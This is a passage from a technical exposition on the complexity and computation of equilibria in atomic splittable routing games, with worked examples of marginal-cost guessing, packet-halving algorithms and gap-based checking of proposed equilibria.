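The exact equilibrium may be irrational. If f(x) = 1 − x² on the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the equilibrium of the two-player game above is x = y = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. Routing games with curved latencies can have irrational equilibria too. With piecewise-linear latencies, however, *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* proves that a splittable routing game always has a rational equilibrium and that finding one exactly is in PPAD.

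Finding an equilibrium of a routing game can be hard even with straight-line latencies if the latencies differ between players. Klimm and Warode proved in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* that the problem is then PPAD-complete, even with two players on a network without crossing links.

They also give a method that is not guaranteed to be fast. It multiplies all demands by a number λ and follows the equilibrium as λ moves from 0 to 1. The two haulage firms, with 6λ units each, use only the north road until λ = 1/3. After that, each sends 1 + 3λ units north, which gives 4 at λ = 1. The path consists of straight pieces, and a new piece starts when a player begins or stops using a link. When latencies differ between players, λ may have to fall for a while before rising again, and the number of pieces may be exponential.

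Adding a limit on players' costs makes the problem harder still. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a routing game has an equilibrium in which no player's cost exceeds a given number.

### Parallel links and polymatroids

Simple strategy sets can make an equilibrium tractable to compute even when the latency functions are hard to work with. For parallel links with increasing convex latencies, Bhaskar and Lolakapuri reduce the problem to guessing each player's marginal cost.

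Suppose we guess that both haulage firms have marginal cost 22. On the north road, each firm's marginal cost is 10 + load + own traffic. Adding the two firms' marginal costs gives 20 + 3 × load = 44, so the load is 8 and each firm sends 4. The same calculation for the south road gives a load of 4, or 2 per firm. Each firm then sends 6 units in total, which equals its demand, so the guess is right. A guess of 25 would give 8 units per firm, and a guess of 20.5 would give 5.

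Raising one player's marginal cost raises that player's total and never raises the others', so a binary search can find the right marginal costs. With several players the searches are nested, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of players. Another version of the algorithm is exponential only in the number of links. An equilibrium can therefore be computed quickly if there are few players or few links.

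In November 2026 Harks published an exact polynomial-time algorithm for a much wider class of strategy sets, in which each player chooses from the base polytope of a polymatroid. The latency functions must be straight lines with positive slopes, but they may differ between players. Such differences make the problem PPAD-complete on general networks.

The algorithm computes equilibria for smaller and smaller packets. Suppose the south road takes 17 minutes instead of 16, plus one per unit, so the equilibrium equations are 4a + 2b = 25 and 2a + 4b = 25. With packets of 8, neither firm has a full packet to send, so sending nothing is an equilibrium. With packets of 4, each firm has one packet and sends it north. With packets of 2, each firm has 2 more units to place and sends them south.

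Each firm still sends 4 units on the north road when the packets have size 1 or 1/2. At size 1/4, firm A's best choice is 4.25, so it moves one packet to the north road and the equilibrium becomes (4.25, 4).

Each halving of the packet size changes the equilibrium only a little, so the algorithm can freeze most of the traffic and solve a small game with the rest. The size of this game doesn't depend on the demands. The algorithm leaves enough traffic unfrozen on each resource that no player would want to move a frozen packet. For a demand of a million units, it reaches packets of size 1 after about 20 halvings.

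Halving the packet size further brings the packet equilibrium as close as we like to the exact one, and the algorithm then recovers the exact fractions. In the example, the two equations have determinant 12, so the denominator of the solution is at most 12. Two different fractions with denominators of at most 12 differ by at least 1/144. With packets of 1/512, the packet equilibrium is at most 1/512 from the exact one, so the exact value must be 25/6, the only such fraction within that distance.

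For general polymatroids, rounding the limits to whole packets can break the rule of diminishing increases that defines a polymatroid. Suppose a player can put at most 1 unit on any one resource, 2 on any two and 3 on any three. Rounded up to packets of 2, the limits become 2, 2 and 4, so a second resource adds nothing to the limit and a third adds 2. Harks restores the rule by adding a correction that depends on the number of resources in the set.

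The proven running time is still far from practical, because the bound on the number of calls to the main subroutine grows as n⁶m²³ for n players and m resources. In practice, using one of the simpler methods and then checking the answer is probably better, even without a guarantee of convergence.

### Checking a proposed answer

We can test any profile, however it was computed, by calculating how much each player could save by changing only their own choice. When each player's available choices don't depend on what the others choose, the total of these savings is the maximum of the Nikaido-Isoda function over the players' alternative choices, with the tested profile held fixed. This total, often called the gap, is zero exactly when the profile is an equilibrium. Berridge and Krawczyk stop their algorithm when the gap falls below a chosen tolerance.

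At the profile (0.6, 0.6) in the two-link game, each player's cost is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.52. Each player's best response is to send 0.7 over A, which gives a cost of 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.51. Each player could therefore lower its cost by 0.01, and the gap, which is the sum of these reductions, is 0.02.

This calculation requires an exact best response for each player, because a poor one would make the gap look smaller than it is. When costs are convex, marginal costs give an upper bound on each player's saving. A player can save at most the current difference in marginal cost times the amount they can move. At (0.6, 0.6) the difference is 0.2 and each player can move at most 0.4 units to A, so the bound is 0.08 each. On a network, computing the bound only requires finding the route with the lowest marginal cost for each player.

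If players share a constraint, we should calculate separately how much each player could save by changing only its own choice. At the haulage firms' equilibrium (4, 3) under the 7-unit limit, neither firm can save anything. But maximising the Nikaido–Isoda function over all allowed profiles gives 0.25 there, because firm A can then give up room for firm B. This joint test detects only normalised equilibria.

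If the gap is small, no player can gain much by moving alone, which is enough for many purposes. A reduction of 0.01 in a cost of 1.52 is less than 1%, which may well be smaller than the error in the latency estimates.

A small gap does not prove that an exact equilibrium is nearby. If a single player picks x between 0 and 1 at cost 0.001x, the gap at x = 1 is only 0.001, but the equilibrium is at the other end, x = 0. In a game that fails Rosen's conditions, there may be no equilibrium at all, however small the gap is.

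If the game is strongly monotone, we can turn the gap into a bound on the distance. Let d be the distance from the current profile to the equilibrium, and let K be the largest second derivative of any player's cost along a line in that player's own strategy set. If every player considers moving a fraction t of the way to their equilibrium choice, with the others fixed, their savings add up to at least tμd² − t²Kd²/2. Choosing t = μ/K gives

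gap ≥ μ²d²/(2K), so d ≤ √(2K × gap)/μ.

In the two-link game, K = 2 and μ = 1, so a profile with a gap of 0.02 is at most √0.08 ≈ 0.28 from the equilibrium. The true distance is about 0.09.

A gap of zero doesn't show that the equilibrium is the only one or the best one. In the triangle of three towns, the equilibrium with detours is worse than the one without, but both have a gap of zero.
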